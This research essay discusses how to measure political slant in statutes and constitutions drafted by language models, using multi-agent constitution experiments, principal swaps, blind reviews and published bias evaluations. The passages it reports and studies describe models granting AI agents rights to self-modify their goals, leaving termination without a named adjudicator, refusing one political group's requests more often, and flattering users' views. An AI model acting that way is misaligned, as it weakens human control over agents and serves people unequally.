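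Outside the core, the families differed, sometimes greatly. Cognitive autonomy and expression made up 50% of GLM's clauses but 12% of GPT-OSS's. Red lines and harm made up about 20% of clauses for both DeepSeek and Gemini, and around 8% for both Mistral and GLM. GLM ran only four sessions, so its share could change with more. The coding was also imprecise. Two of the researchers independently coded a sample of 100 clauses and chose the same theme 64% of the time, though this level of disagreement does not easily explain a gap as large as that between 12% and 50%.

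All the families worked from the same briefs, so these differences must come from the models or from how each handled the roles. They are good evidence that the choice of model affects a constitution's contents, but not yet evidence of slant in a known direction. Ricaud and Galushko measured themes and novelty. They did not place any draft on a left-right scale, and they state that they did not measure what kind of legal bias each model has. The share of clauses a draft gives to a subject is also a poor guide to how well it protects that subject, since one firm clause on free expression may be worth more than six vague ones.

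Their measure of novelty compares each clause with passages from 187 national constitutions, three human rights instruments and five digital-rights texts, using software that converts meaning and vocabulary into numbers. Clauses on equality were closest to human law, and those on sharing computing resources were furthest from it. Some borrowing was nearly word for word. For example, Mistral reproduced the definition of consent in the European Union's data protection law, although no one had asked for European data law and it was not among the documents the debaters could consult.

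### How the set-up entered the text

The Digital Rights Expert supplied 36% of the clauses that Ricaud and Galushko could trace to an opening proposal, while the other regular debaters supplied around 15% each. Ricaud and Galushko attribute the Expert's influence to speaking first. The software loaded the debaters alphabetically by file name, which put the Expert first in all 40 sessions and at the head of the secretary's pooled list. The list kept this order even with the names removed.

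They may be right, but the Expert was also the only one of the five regular debaters with a set of reference documents, and its speciality, digital rights, suited the task. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the order of the debaters never changed; shuffling them would have helped to do so. If order is the cause, a city that gives a model a set of submissions on its Permits Act may get a law that favours whichever submission comes first.

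The Hegemon, in contrast, had no measurable effect on the themes of the constitutions. In Mistral's and Elephant Alpha's sessions, it didn't act like an authoritarian. Its opening proposals were indistinguishable from cooperative ones, and it voted for every clause. GLM's Hegemon voted against 94% of clauses and still had no visible effect on the text. So a model told to take a side may not do so, and even a side that one persona argues hard for may not appear in the text when another persona writes the draft.

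The debate had a modest effect on what the constitutions covered. Two newer models redrafted them, once from the opening proposals and once from the arguments that followed. The share of clauses on non-discrimination was 4.2% in the drafts based on the proposals and 6.9% in those based on the arguments, while the share on transparency fell from 14.3% to 11.5%.

### What the models left out

Only 13 of the 40 constitutions mention humans. Four of these come from the 20 sessions in which humans could not enter the virtual world, and nine from the 20 in which they could. Gemini and Mistral wrote 27 of the 33 clauses that mention humans. The brief described humans as visitors at most and did not ask for provisions about them, so the models were arguably following it when they left humans out. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that anyone who wants human accountability in such a text has to put it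 in the brief.

Of the constitutions' 49 clauses on self-modification, 41 grant it as a right, four restrict it and none bans it. Some of these rights let agents change their own goals and values. Ricaud and Galushko think the models treated self-modification like learning, the closest human equivalent, without accounting for how much further it goes. Whatever the cause, the clauses as a whole are slanted against the interests of people who might need to control such agents.

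The models had plenty of human law to borrow from when writing about termination, including courts, appeals and remedies. They wrote 86 clauses on ending an agent's existence, across 38 constitutions. Of these, 27 require due process or some form of adjudication but name no adjudicator, so they leave open who makes the most important decision. Only 18 specify who may end an agent. Most offer no remedy for wrongful termination.

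The instructions may partly explain this. The secretary had to compress each constitution into two to four articles with three to five points each, which left little room for a court system. Brevity can't explain everything, because the same constitutions included rules about sharing idle processors. Still, the researchers used fairly small models and did not test whether a longer text would have included a judge.

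### A proposal for human states

Some people have informally tried drafting constitutions for human states with chatbots. The Fulcrum's *Part IV* belongs to a series that used ChatGPT to generate seven constitutions for the United States, one per generation. The bill of rights for Generation Z opens with access to the internet. Canopy Forum's *The Ethical Spirit of AI Constitutionalism* (2025) describes an experiment with a new constitution for Louisiana, in which the author asked ChatGPT about abortion and voting rights and thought the reply contained "smuggled-in values". These are anecdotes about older models. Nobody appears to have applied Law and Versteeg's index to constitutions that models drafted for human states, so what follows is a proposal.

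A researcher could give several models the population, income and legal tradition of the same invented country and ask each model to write its constitution many times. If the country were real, the models might reproduce its existing constitution, which they have probably seen in training. Constitutional lawyers would write drafts from the same brief, because estimating leakage requires a comparison.

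Coders who do not know who wrote each draft would then answer the 60 questions. A model could do much of this work. *Towards Human-Level Text Coding with LLMs* (2023) found that models could label policy documents about as well as people could, and did best when given a detailed codebook with definitions and examples. People should still code a sample, particularly of borderline cases such as whether "liberty" covers arrest.

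The researcher would keep the cutting lines that Law and Versteeg estimated from real constitutions and place each draft where those lines mispredict the fewest of its 60 answers. Re-estimating the lines with the drafts included would let a few hundred similar drafts change the scale used to measure them. If the models' drafts averaged 0.20 and the lawyers' −0.10, the estimated leakage would be 0.30 towards the statist end, about a third of the distance between the United States and Germany.

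The main difficulty is that models may include nearly everything. If a draft contains almost every provision on the list, nearly all its answers are Yes, and they barely constrain its ideology score. Limiting the number of rights a draft can include would force the model to choose. A hypothetical list might have only three libertarian provisions (a ban on torture, a right to a lawyer and judicial review) and three statist ones (a right to work, free education and duties for citizens).

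| Draft | Libertarian provisions | Statist provisions | Statist minus libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, no limit | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Model, no limit | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Lawyers, at most three | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Model, at most three | 1 | 2 | +1 |

Without a limit, the draft looks moderate because the model left nothing out. With a limit, the model keeps two of the statist provisions and drops judicial review and the right to a lawyer. The researcher should report both results, because a client who sets no limit will get the longer draft.

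The 2011 list would need additions. It has no item for internet access, so it would miss the opening right of the Generation Z constitution. The researcher could sort provisions the list doesn't cover into themes, as Ricaud and Galushko did. For each right, the researcher also needs to ask who decides disputes about it and what remedy a person gets. Without these questions, a guarantee of due process with no adjudicator would score the same Yes as one with a court, a deadline and an appeal.

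## Unequal service: changing the person or party the draft is for

Coding a draft's provisions shows what the draft contains, but not whether the model would have served an opposing client equally well. If a model drafts nearly everything a builders' association could hope for but only a mild compromise for a group of neighbours, neither client can tell from its own draft that the other was served differently.

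A *principal swap* can reveal unequal service by giving a model the same brief on behalf of different people or parties and comparing the drafts. Nobody appears to have published a principal swap on statutes. The closest studies compare essays, arguments and answers that models wrote for opposing political sides, so their results may not apply to legal drafting.

### A swap on the Permits Act

Suppose the only change to the council's brief is an added sentence that names the client as either the city's builders' association or its neighbourhood associations. The model writes many drafts for each client. Scorers who can't see the client's name then rate every draft from 0 to 10 on how much it favours builders. Each of the five contested clauses earns 2 points if it favours builders, 0 if it favours neighbours and 1 if it falls in between, as a right of appeal for people on the same street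 would.

The builders' lawyers would write a draft that scores 8, and the neighbours' lawyers would write one that scores 2. The model's drafts average 7 when written for the builders and 5 when written for the neighbours.

movement = (7 − 5) / (8 − 2) = 1/3

midpoint shift = (7 + 5)/2 − (8 + 2)/2 = +1

When the client changes, the model's drafts move a third as far as the lawyers', and the midpoint of the model's drafts is one point towards builders. Either number can change without the other, as more hypothetical drafters show.

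| Drafter | For builders | For neighbours | Movement | Midpoint shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clients' own lawyers | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| The model in the example | 7 | 5 | 1/3 | +1 |
| A model that ignores the client | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| A model that follows the client but leans | 9 | 3 | 1 | +1 |
| A model that caricatures the client | 10 | 0 | 1.67 | 0 |

In the example, the model's draft for the builders falls 1 point short of their lawyers' draft, and its draft for the neighbours falls 3 points short. Weak movement accounts for a 2-point shortfall in each draft. The midpoint shift then reduces the builders' shortfall by 1 point and increases the neighbours' by 1. If the developer trained the model to follow its clients better, movement might rise to 1 while the shift stayed the same, and the builders' draft would score 9 and the neighbours' 3.

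The midpoint shift is also the model's average leakage over the two clients, (−1 + 3)/2 = +1. A researcher who tested only the builders' request would have found a leakage of −1 and concluded that the model favours neighbours.

Opposing requests are rarely equivalent, though. State housing law might forbid a city to reject most blocks of flats but not limit how many it approves, and then no lawyer could write the neighbours a draft that scored 2. Measuring movement against the lawyers' drafts rather than the ends of the scale allows for this. If the law kept the neighbours' lawyers at 4, the model's 7 and 5 would cover half the distance between the lawyers' drafts, with no midpoint shift.

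### How many drafts it takes

Suppose the scores of each client's drafts have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With *n* drafts per client, the standard error of the gap between the clients is 1.5 × √(2/*n*). With one draft per client, the standard error is 2.1 points, larger than the 2-point gap the researcher is looking for. With ten drafts per client, it falls to 0.67, so a 2-point gap is about three times the standard error and would rarely occur by chance.

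A researcher needs about 16 × (1.5/*d*)² drafts per client to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of *d* points at the usual 5% threshold. That is 9 drafts for a gap of 2 points, 36 for a gap of 1 and 144 for half a point. The midpoint shift of 1 is about as easy to detect as the gap of 2 if the researcher knows the lawyers' positions exactly. If those positions also come from ten drafts per client, and the lawyers' drafts vary as much as the model's, the standard error of the shift rises from 0.34 to 0.47.

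More drafts of the Permits Act would not show how the model behaves on rent, policing or fishing rights. Suppose its midpoint shift varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 1 point. Eighty drafts of the Permits Act would give a standard error of 0.17 for the shift on housing, but about 1.0 for the model's general shift. Spreading the 80 drafts over 20 briefs, with two drafts per client for each brief, would reduce the standard error for the general shift to 0.28.

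Real models vary from run to run. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models differently framed political questions five times each. On multiple-choice questions with a slanted premise, the least consistent model contradicted itself between runs 17% of the time, and the others less than 9%. Written answers varied more, partly because grader models had to judge the position each one took. A statute of several pages leaves room for even more variation.

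### Flattery and stereotype

Naming a client tells a model whom to serve, but it can also affect the draft in other ways. Model output tends to agree with the person asking, and it may also reflect assumptions about that person.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues placed a short profile of an invented user before questions from national election surveys. The 2,700 profiles varied in political ideology, race, gender, age and level of education. In all eight models with enough usable answers, liberal and conservative profiles moved the answers in opposite directions. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and to conservatives was 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B.

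When the question is what policy a country should have, a model that shifts its answer towards the asker's views is flattering them, because the right policy does not depend on who asks. A drafter, however, is supposed to move towards the client. If drafts change a lot in a principal swap, that could therefore mean that the model identifies what each client wants, or only that it repeats each client's views.

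Another risk is that the model drafts for a stereotype of the client. If the prompt says only that the client is a neighbourhood association, the model has to infer what the association wants. Some neighbourhood groups campaign for more housing, and a restrictive Act would not serve them. Race, gender, age and education changed the survey answers only slightly and in no consistent pattern, which is mildly reassuring. But answers on a five-point scale would not show which clauses a model would add because the client is a pensioner, and attaching party names to parliamentary motions did change some models' votes.

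A researcher can separate the effect of the client's name from the effect of the client's wishes by varying both. In another invented experiment, each client asks either for speed or for protection against bad buildings, and the wording of each request is the same for every client. The average scores are as follows.

| Client | Asks for speed | Asks for protection |
|---|---|---|
| Builders | 7.5 | 4.5 |
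| Neighbours | 6.5 | 3.5 |

Changing the client's stated wishes moves the draft's score by 3 points, and changing only the named client moves it by 1. When neighbours and builders ask for speed in the same words, the neighbours' draft scores one point lower on speed. The model may be making a reasonable guess about what each client wants in clauses the request did not mention. The researcher can test this by stating the client's wishes on all five clauses and checking whether the gap disappears.

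Identical wording isolates the effect of the name, but real clients use their own words, which also affect the answer. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed only contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The change moved the answer to the other side of the issue in 16.9% of matched pairs among the seven open-weight models and 4.2% among three closed models. Builders will write about a "housing shortage" and neighbours about "overdevelopment", so changing the wording along with the client would better reflect the drafts each client receives.

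A measure of unequal service should also count missing drafts. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts with profiles, and it failed more often when the invented user was conservative. If a model refused four in ten of one group's requests and did excellent work on the other six, an average over the finished drafts would show excellent service.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

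In its November 2025 evaluation Anthropic swapped the request instead of the client. Its 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, for instance on Democratic and Republican healthcare policies, cover 150 topics and nine types of task, among them persuasive essays, evaluations of evidence, stories and jokes. A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked the responses for three things:

- *even-handedness*: whether both requests got similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence;
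- *opposing perspectives*: whether a response acknowledged the other side;
- *refusals*: whether the model declined to help.

Responses that gave one side three developed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points would score badly on even-handedness. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% on this measure, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Anthropic considers the top four about equal. The Claude models had a system prompt that asks for even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt, so the test conditions were not quite the same.

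The test can detect that one side got a worse draft than the other, but the published percentage does not show which side. If 94% of the 1,350 pairs pass, 81 fail. Those 81 could all favour Democrats, which would be a clear lean, or split 41 to 40, which would be almost none.

Anthropic also used other graders because Sonnet 4.5 was grading its own answers along with the others. Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Because most pairs pass, much of this agreement could occur by chance. Two graders who each independently passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time.

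Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts and found the largest gap between its grades and Claude's on Llama 4. The two graders disagreed because they applied different standards of equal service. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response only said that the issue was complex and opinions differed, while Claude failed such pairs. Claude's standard suits drafting better, since a paragraph about complexity doesn't give a client the Act they asked for.

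In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on articles written from four editorial stances, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and then ran Anthropic's 1,350 pairs. The model scored 82.0% as released and 49.8% after the tuning, averaged over five training runs, so the test does react to deliberately introduced slant. Because the articles leaned both ways, the drop probably reflects erratic side-taking rather than a lean in one direction. Refusals also fell, from 8.7% to 3.8%, which would have looked like an improvement to anyone watching only the refusal rate.

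Harris and colleagues reported 82.0% for a small, old Llama model, well above the 66% that Anthropic reported for the much larger Llama 4. But Harris and colleagues used a different grader and instructed the model to be unbiased, so scores from different teams' runs of this test should not be compared.

Newer Claude models score close to the maximum. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was within about a percentage point of two earlier models on even-handedness and refused 4.7% of the requests. In September it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% on even-handedness without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and that refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from humorous stories that argue a political position and from requests to convince the user of one, neither of which much resembles drafting a statute. Scores are also now so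 high that the test can do little to distinguish between good models.

### OpenAI's charged questions

OpenAI published its evaluation a month before Anthropic's. It has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has a neutral version, two mildly slanted versions and two emotionally charged ones. On the US border, the neutral question asks what part the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. The charged liberal question includes a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one describes an invasion and asks why the country does not use its military.

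A grader model scored each answer from 0 to 1, where 0 means no bias. The score covered five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing without a valid reason. The worst scores were 0.138 for the older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Answers showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions, more on charged questions, and the most on charged liberal ones.

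OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses to real users show any political bias. Few of those users ask slanted political questions, so the figure can't be used to predict how ChatGPT responds to a request for a partisan bill.

In this evaluation, the ideal model may adapt its tone to the user, but its reasoning and coverage should be the same whoever asks. Anthropic has trained Claude with a similar aim since early 2024, rewarding traits such as answering so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal. These goals are sensible for a chatbot that answers questions, but a drafter with the same habit would ignore its clients. It is unclear whether a client's name alone would trigger OpenAI's exception for users who ask for one side.

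The stronger pull of charged liberal questions suggests a midpoint shift only if the liberal and conservative questions are equally charged. The liberal question about the border asks why an existing policy continues, while the conservative one proposes a new policy, and there is no obvious way to compare how charged they are. Models that stick to the facts can also appear biased when the facts on a contested issue favor one side, as in studies mentioned in Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias*. If the evidence that new flats lower rents were much stronger than the evidence against, an honest pair of essays on the subject would be lopsided.

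This excuse is weaker for statutes. A clause that puts the burden of proof on objectors is neither true nor false, so accuracy can't explain why a model writes it for one client and won't write the reverse for the other. Accuracy could still explain differences between the preambles, which often assert facts.

### Scoring framing and helpfulness separately

In May 2026 a stricter test produced much lower scores. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) matched 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded ones, such as Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan and gun control with Second Amendment rights. They asked models to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is. With five wordings for each of these four judgments, the test has 50 × 4 × 5 = 1,000 paired queries.

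In one pair of prompts, GPT-5.5 answered a hostile prompt about Christianity by listing ten kinds of harm. Given the same prompt about Islam, it declined to write a blanket attack and offered narrower criticisms of particular laws, movements and interpretations. Either answer might seem reasonable alone, and the person who asked would rarely see both to compare them.

A grader compares the two responses in each pair for asymmetric framing, using a list of 38 techniques such as loaded words, selective caveats and uneven scepticism. It rates the pair as having no, slight or frequent bias. Each response also gets a separate helpfulness rating. The table gives both scores (higher is better), along with results from the researchers' own run of Anthropic's pairs on some of the same models.

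| Model | Framing | Helpfulness | Anthropic's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% | – |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after the researchers' training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

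GPT-5.5 scored 90% on Anthropic's pairs and 38.0% on framing, so a model can give both sides substantial help and still write about them in different tones. Some of the gap comes from how strict the framing grader is. Other graders used different thresholds for bias but ranked the models in the same order, so the ranking is more informative than the scores. Some of the gap also comes from the list of subjects, which pairs systemic racism with rugged individualism. A model loses points for arguing more warmly that rugged individualism is good, so 100% is not a sensible target on this list.

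A model can earn a good framing score by being equally evasive with everyone. If it answers every request with caveats and a summary of both sides, the two responses match but neither is useful. The drafting equivalent is a model that writes 5 for builders and 5 for neighbours. A helpfulness score has the opposite weakness, because a model that complies fully with every prompt will score well even if it writes more venomously about one side's heroes than the other's.

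Phan and colleagues call their second measure "helpfulness consistency", but it averages scores for individual responses without comparing the two sides. If partial help counts as half, a model that helps the left fully and the right not at all scores 50%, and so does a model that gives everybody partial help. Only the framing score could distinguish these two models. The table also cannot show which way any of the models leans, because neither score distinguishes a left lean from a right lean.

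Instructions alone raised one score but lowered the other. With the even-handedness prompt that Anthropic uses on its website, Claude Opus 4.7's framing score rose from 39.3% to 50.8% while its helpfulness score fell from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average of the two hardly changed. The model had mostly turned full answers into partial ones.

Reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts raised both in Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. For half of the prompts, the reward depended only on how helpful the answer was. For the other half, another model first wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer. A grader placed each new answer between the two samples on a scale from 1 to 5, with the highest reward at 3, and the program multiplied this reward by one for helpfulness. Multiplying keeps evasive answers from being rewarded. A perfectly balanced answer that helps nobody, with 1 for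 balance and 0 for helpfulness, gets a total of 0, whereas adding the rewards would give it 1, the same as a helpful but badly lopsided answer.

The framing score rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and the helpfulness score from 51.6% to 95.1%. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader in training and GPT-5.5 for the final scores, so the gains did not come simply from fitting the model to the grader that tested it. The model's score on Anthropic's pairs, which use quite different prompts, rose from 82% to 98%.

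"Balanced" here means halfway between two samples that a model wrote. As Phan and colleagues acknowledge, if the right-leaning samples are milder than the left-leaning ones, the trained model will learn an off-centre midpoint. A drafter would also need a different target, because builders who ask for a builders' Act want a draft that scores 8, and a reward that peaks in the middle would push it towards 5. For legislation, the reward could peak where opposing clients' drafts fall short of what they asked for by small and equal amounts.

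### When nobody is named

A model can serve both sides equally and still lean when the brief names neither. Suppose its drafts score 8 when written for the builders and 2 when written for the neighbours, exactly as their lawyers' drafts would, but 7 when the brief names only the council. Its movement is 1 and its midpoint shift is 0, which is a perfect result in the swap, but every council that has not taken sides gets a builder-friendly Act. A principal swap therefore needs a third set of drafts with no partisan client.

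The midpoint of the two partisan versions is a poor substitute for that third set. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, wording and premises from the side labelled "pro", broadly the liberal one, moved the models' answers 0.74 points from their answers to a neutral survey question. Wording and premises from the other side moved them only 0.23 points in the opposite direction. The midpoint of the two framed answers was therefore about a quarter of a point to the liberal side of the neutral answer.

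Phan and colleagues' own results also show that a model can help both sides equally and still lean toward one. They had models choose repeatedly between US policy proposals, without acting for any client, and placed the choices on an axis where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. GPT-5.5, which scored 90% on Anthropic's pairs, came out at −8.0. Training had brought Qwen3-14B to 98% on those pairs, meaning that it treated opposing requests almost identically, but moved its position only from −8.1 to −5.0. The axis is rough because another language model simulated the politicians' preferences, but −5.0 is still far from the middle.

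### What a swap on statutes would add

These evaluations all score qualities of prose and argument, such as depth, evidence, tone and willingness to engage. Two statutes could match on all of them and still serve their clients very unequally. Suppose the neighbours' draft states that the board "must consider the effect of a building on adjoining gardens", while the builders' draft states that an objection "has no effect unless the objector proves harm". The clauses are similar in length and seriousness, but under the builders' clause any objection fails without proof of harm, whereas a board could satisfy the neighbours' clause by considering the gardens and approving the building anyway. A grader looking for comparable engagement might miss this difference, which lawyers would find if asked what each client could enforce in court.

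Concessions also work differently in law. In an essay, a sentence beginning with "however" does the client little harm and may make the argument more persuasive. The closest equivalent in a statute is an exception, which the other side can use. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 offers opposing perspectives nearly twice as often as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. If that habit carried over into legislation, the model might write more exceptions into every client's draft, or only into one side's. Counting the exceptions that each client's draft makes for its opponents would show which.

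The quality of drafting may also differ between clients. Lawyers could check every draft for undefined terms, conflicts with state law and duties that nobody has the power to carry out. If the neighbours' drafts averaged three such faults and the builders' drafts one, the neighbours would be getting worse service, even if each side's drafts scored exactly the same as drafts by its own lawyers.

A study of 20 briefs, each drafted ten times for each of three clients (two opposed and one neutral), would need 600 drafts. A model could write these cheaply, but the lawyers' drafts that set the endpoints would be expensive. To save money, a researcher could have lawyers mark up a model's draft to show what they would change for each client. The opposed clients could be landlords and tenants, employers and unions, or established taxi firms and newcomers, instead of Democrats and Republicans. These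 pairs would test the conflicts of interest that statutes mostly settle, and could also be used in countries whose parties do not line up like America's.

The researcher should also let the clients reply to the first draft. Anthropic, Phan and colleagues, and Macmillan-Scott and colleagues all graded one response to one prompt, but a legislative aide can send a draft back. Suppose the neighbours' 5 drops to 2 once they ask the model to make the Act stronger for residents. They can then correct the unequal service with one more message, provided they know the first draft is weak. A lawyer on the association's committee would probably notice, but without one the neighbours might take that draft to the council.

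## Perceived slant: blind review by experts and by opposing sides

The neighbours will send their weak draft back only if someone notices that it is weak. A *blind review* measures what readers notice by having them judge drafts without knowing who or what wrote them. Even mistaken perceptions matter, because legislators vote on a bill, and citizens accept or resist it, based on what they think it does.

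Nobody appears to have published a blind study of slant in statutes or constitutions drafted by AI. Existing studies test either the quality of legal texts or the slant of chatbots' answers. The closest to a test of AI drafting is *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025), in which several models and a human expert wrote a consumer complaint for a client who got food poisoning from a restaurant drink. Evaluators scored the drafts and guessed who had written them. They took Claude 3's draft for human work as often as the expert's. The study tested skill rather than slant, because a complaint is supposed to take the client's side.

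### A blind review of the Permits Act

To review the Permits Act, a researcher would give the council's brief to the model and to a group of drafting lawyers, and collect several drafts from each. With only one human draft, the researcher could mistake a single lawyer's habits for those of the whole profession.

The drafts then need to look alike. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) told their models to roughly match the length of professors' sample answers, standardised the typography, and randomised which answer appeared on the left of the screen. For *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), researchers had OpenAI's o3 take law reviews' legal citation exams and transcribed its answers into the layout human applicants used.

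Length needs particular care because readers favor longer answers. Of seven textual features Salinas and colleagues measured, only length clearly raised an answer's chance of winning. Trimming a statute afterwards would change the law, so the brief should set a length for everyone in advance.

Formal defects can also spoil a review. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), graders of Indian law exams found one pilot draft impossible to evaluate because it had so many. A lawyer outside the panel could correct the numbering and cross-references in every draft without changing the substance, and record the changes.

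Half the reviewers should want more building in the city and half should want less. The researcher should ask for their views on housing, not their party, before they read anything. Each reviewer then answers three separate questions:

- How good is the draft as a piece of law?
- Whom does it favour, from −5 (neighbours) to +5 (builders)?
- Would you accept it as the city's law?

Without the first question, reviewers who dislike clumsy wording can record that complaint only under slant or approval. At the end, reviewers say who they think wrote the draft and how sure they are. This question comes last because anyone who expects it will read the Act looking for signs that a chatbot wrote it.

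### What a label does

*It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (Harasta, Novotná and Savelka, 2024) tested how much labelling a document as AI-generated or human-crafted affects lawyers' judgement of it. The researchers wrote two acknowledgements of debt without AI, one about 200 words long and the other about 250, and recruited 75 lawyers and law students in Czechia to rate them from 1 to 5. For 39 participants, the shorter document was labelled as AI-generated and the longer one as human-crafted. The other 36 saw the labels reversed. The average scores for correctness were as follows.

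| Document | Labelled human | Labelled AI | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter | 4.50 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
| Longer | 4.87 | 4.44 | 0.43 |

The label changed the scores by nearly half a point, slightly more than the actual difference between the documents did. Among the students and practising lawyers, 35 people scored the document labelled human higher, 7 scored the one labelled AI higher, and 33 scored the two equally. Students seemed to react more strongly to the label than lawyers did, but that difference could be due to chance.

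Swapping the labels was essential. If everyone had been in the first group, the longer document, labeled "human", would have scored 0.87 points higher than the shorter one, labeled "AI", and the result would have looked like strong evidence against AI drafting.

Harasta and colleagues asked about correctness and language, so their experiment does not show how an AI label would affect perceived slant. The label could lead readers who think machines are impartial to overlook a slant, and lead readers who have heard that chatbots are left-wing to see a left-wing slant in neutral provisions.

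### Agreement between reviewers

If two reviewers of the same draft give unrelated scores, the average of their scores means little. Raw agreement includes some that would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

P is the observed share of agreement and C is the share expected by chance. Suppose two reviewers mark each of 100 clauses as favouring builders or neighbours, and each marks 80 of them as favouring builders. If they marked clauses at random at those rates, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. If they actually agree on 84%, then κ = (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.50, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

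Nearly the same rate of raw agreement can be much stronger evidence of reliability when chance agreement is lower. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, experts sorted answers into correct, incomplete and hallucinated. A second grader agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of a sample of 48, with a kappa of 0.77, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on only about 37%.

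For scores on a scale from −5 to +5, a weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements between reviewers more than small ones. One version takes the average squared difference between two reviewers' scores for the same draft, divides it by the average expected if their scores were paired at random, and subtracts the result from 1. If those averages are 1.5 and 5, the weighted kappa is 1 − 1.5/5 = 0.70.

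Agreement between reviewers also depends on what they are judging. Two specialists who compared patent claims for *Benchmarking Patent Drafting from Inventor-Style Disclosures* (2026) reached a weighted kappa of 0.79 on completeness but 0.65 on legality. Reviewers would probably find it harder to agree on slant than on either of these.

A sound review can still produce low agreement about slant. If builders agree closely among themselves, and so do neighbours, but the two groups disagree, the reviewers are reading carefully and seeing the draft from opposite sides. The researcher should therefore calculate agreement within each side as well as across the whole panel.

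### Correcting for the reviewer's own side

People with strong views tend to see even-handed news coverage as biased against them, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. Reviewers of a draft law may do the same. In an invented review of the Permits Act, the average slant ratings are:

| Draft | Reviewers who want more building | Reviewers who want less | Average of the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
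| Model's | +0.5 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| Lawyers' | −0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 |

Reviewers who want less building rate every draft 2 points further towards builders than the other side does. Both sides nevertheless see the model's drafts as 1 point more favourable to builders than the lawyers' drafts. A simple regression captures this:

rating = −0.5 + 1.0 × (the model wrote it) + 2.0 × (the reviewer wants less building)

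The 1.0 is an estimate of leakage as readers perceive it. Without the correction, an uneven panel could hide this leakage completely. For example, if 30 of the 40 people who read the model's drafts wanted more building, but only 10 of the 40 who read the lawyers' drafts did, both sets of drafts would average +1.0.

The equation assumes that both sides see the same difference between the drafts. If one side saw a difference of 2 points and the other saw none, the average would still be 1.0, but the model's drafts would contain something that only one side notices or minds. Adding a term for each combination of author and side would reveal this.

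No correction can establish which rating represents a neutral draft. Averaging the neighbours' and builders' ratings identifies the neutral point only if their biases are equal and opposite, and neighbours may be more suspicious than builders in general. The difference in ratings between the two sets of drafts does not depend on that assumption.

### Experts as reviewers

The most thorough blind comparison of legal writing by people and models is about teaching. Salinas and colleagues recruited 16 contract law professors from 14 US law schools, all of whom taught from the same casebook. The professors submitted questions that students might ask after class, and the researchers chose 40. Each professor then answered ten questions that other professors had submitted, spending about three minutes on each and avoiding research where possible. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM,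 answered the same questions, and NotebookLM had access to the casebook.

The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons, choosing each time which of two answers they would rather give a student. They never judged their own answers and could not declare a tie. When an AI answer was paired with a human one, they chose the AI answer 75.33% of the time. Every professor chose the AI answer more often than the human one, and the lowest individual rate was 56%. Professors flagged 12.06% of their colleagues' answers as harmful to learning, compared with 3.53% of the AI answers.

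The result is impressive evidence of quality, although the human answers were written in a hurry. It doesn't measure slant, because nobody asked the professors whom an answer favoured. Sarath Sanga, one of the researchers, points out in Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* that two opposing legal arguments can both be good. By the same reasoning, an expert could give top marks to both a builders' Act and a neighbours' Act. High quality may even make slant harder to spot if a council assumes that a well-drafted bill is also fair.

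Salinas and colleagues also argue that the professors were applying a shared professional standard. If *c* of *K* judges prefer the AI answer in a pair, the share of judges' pairings that agree is

1 − 2*c*(*K* − *c*) / (*K*(*K* − 1)),

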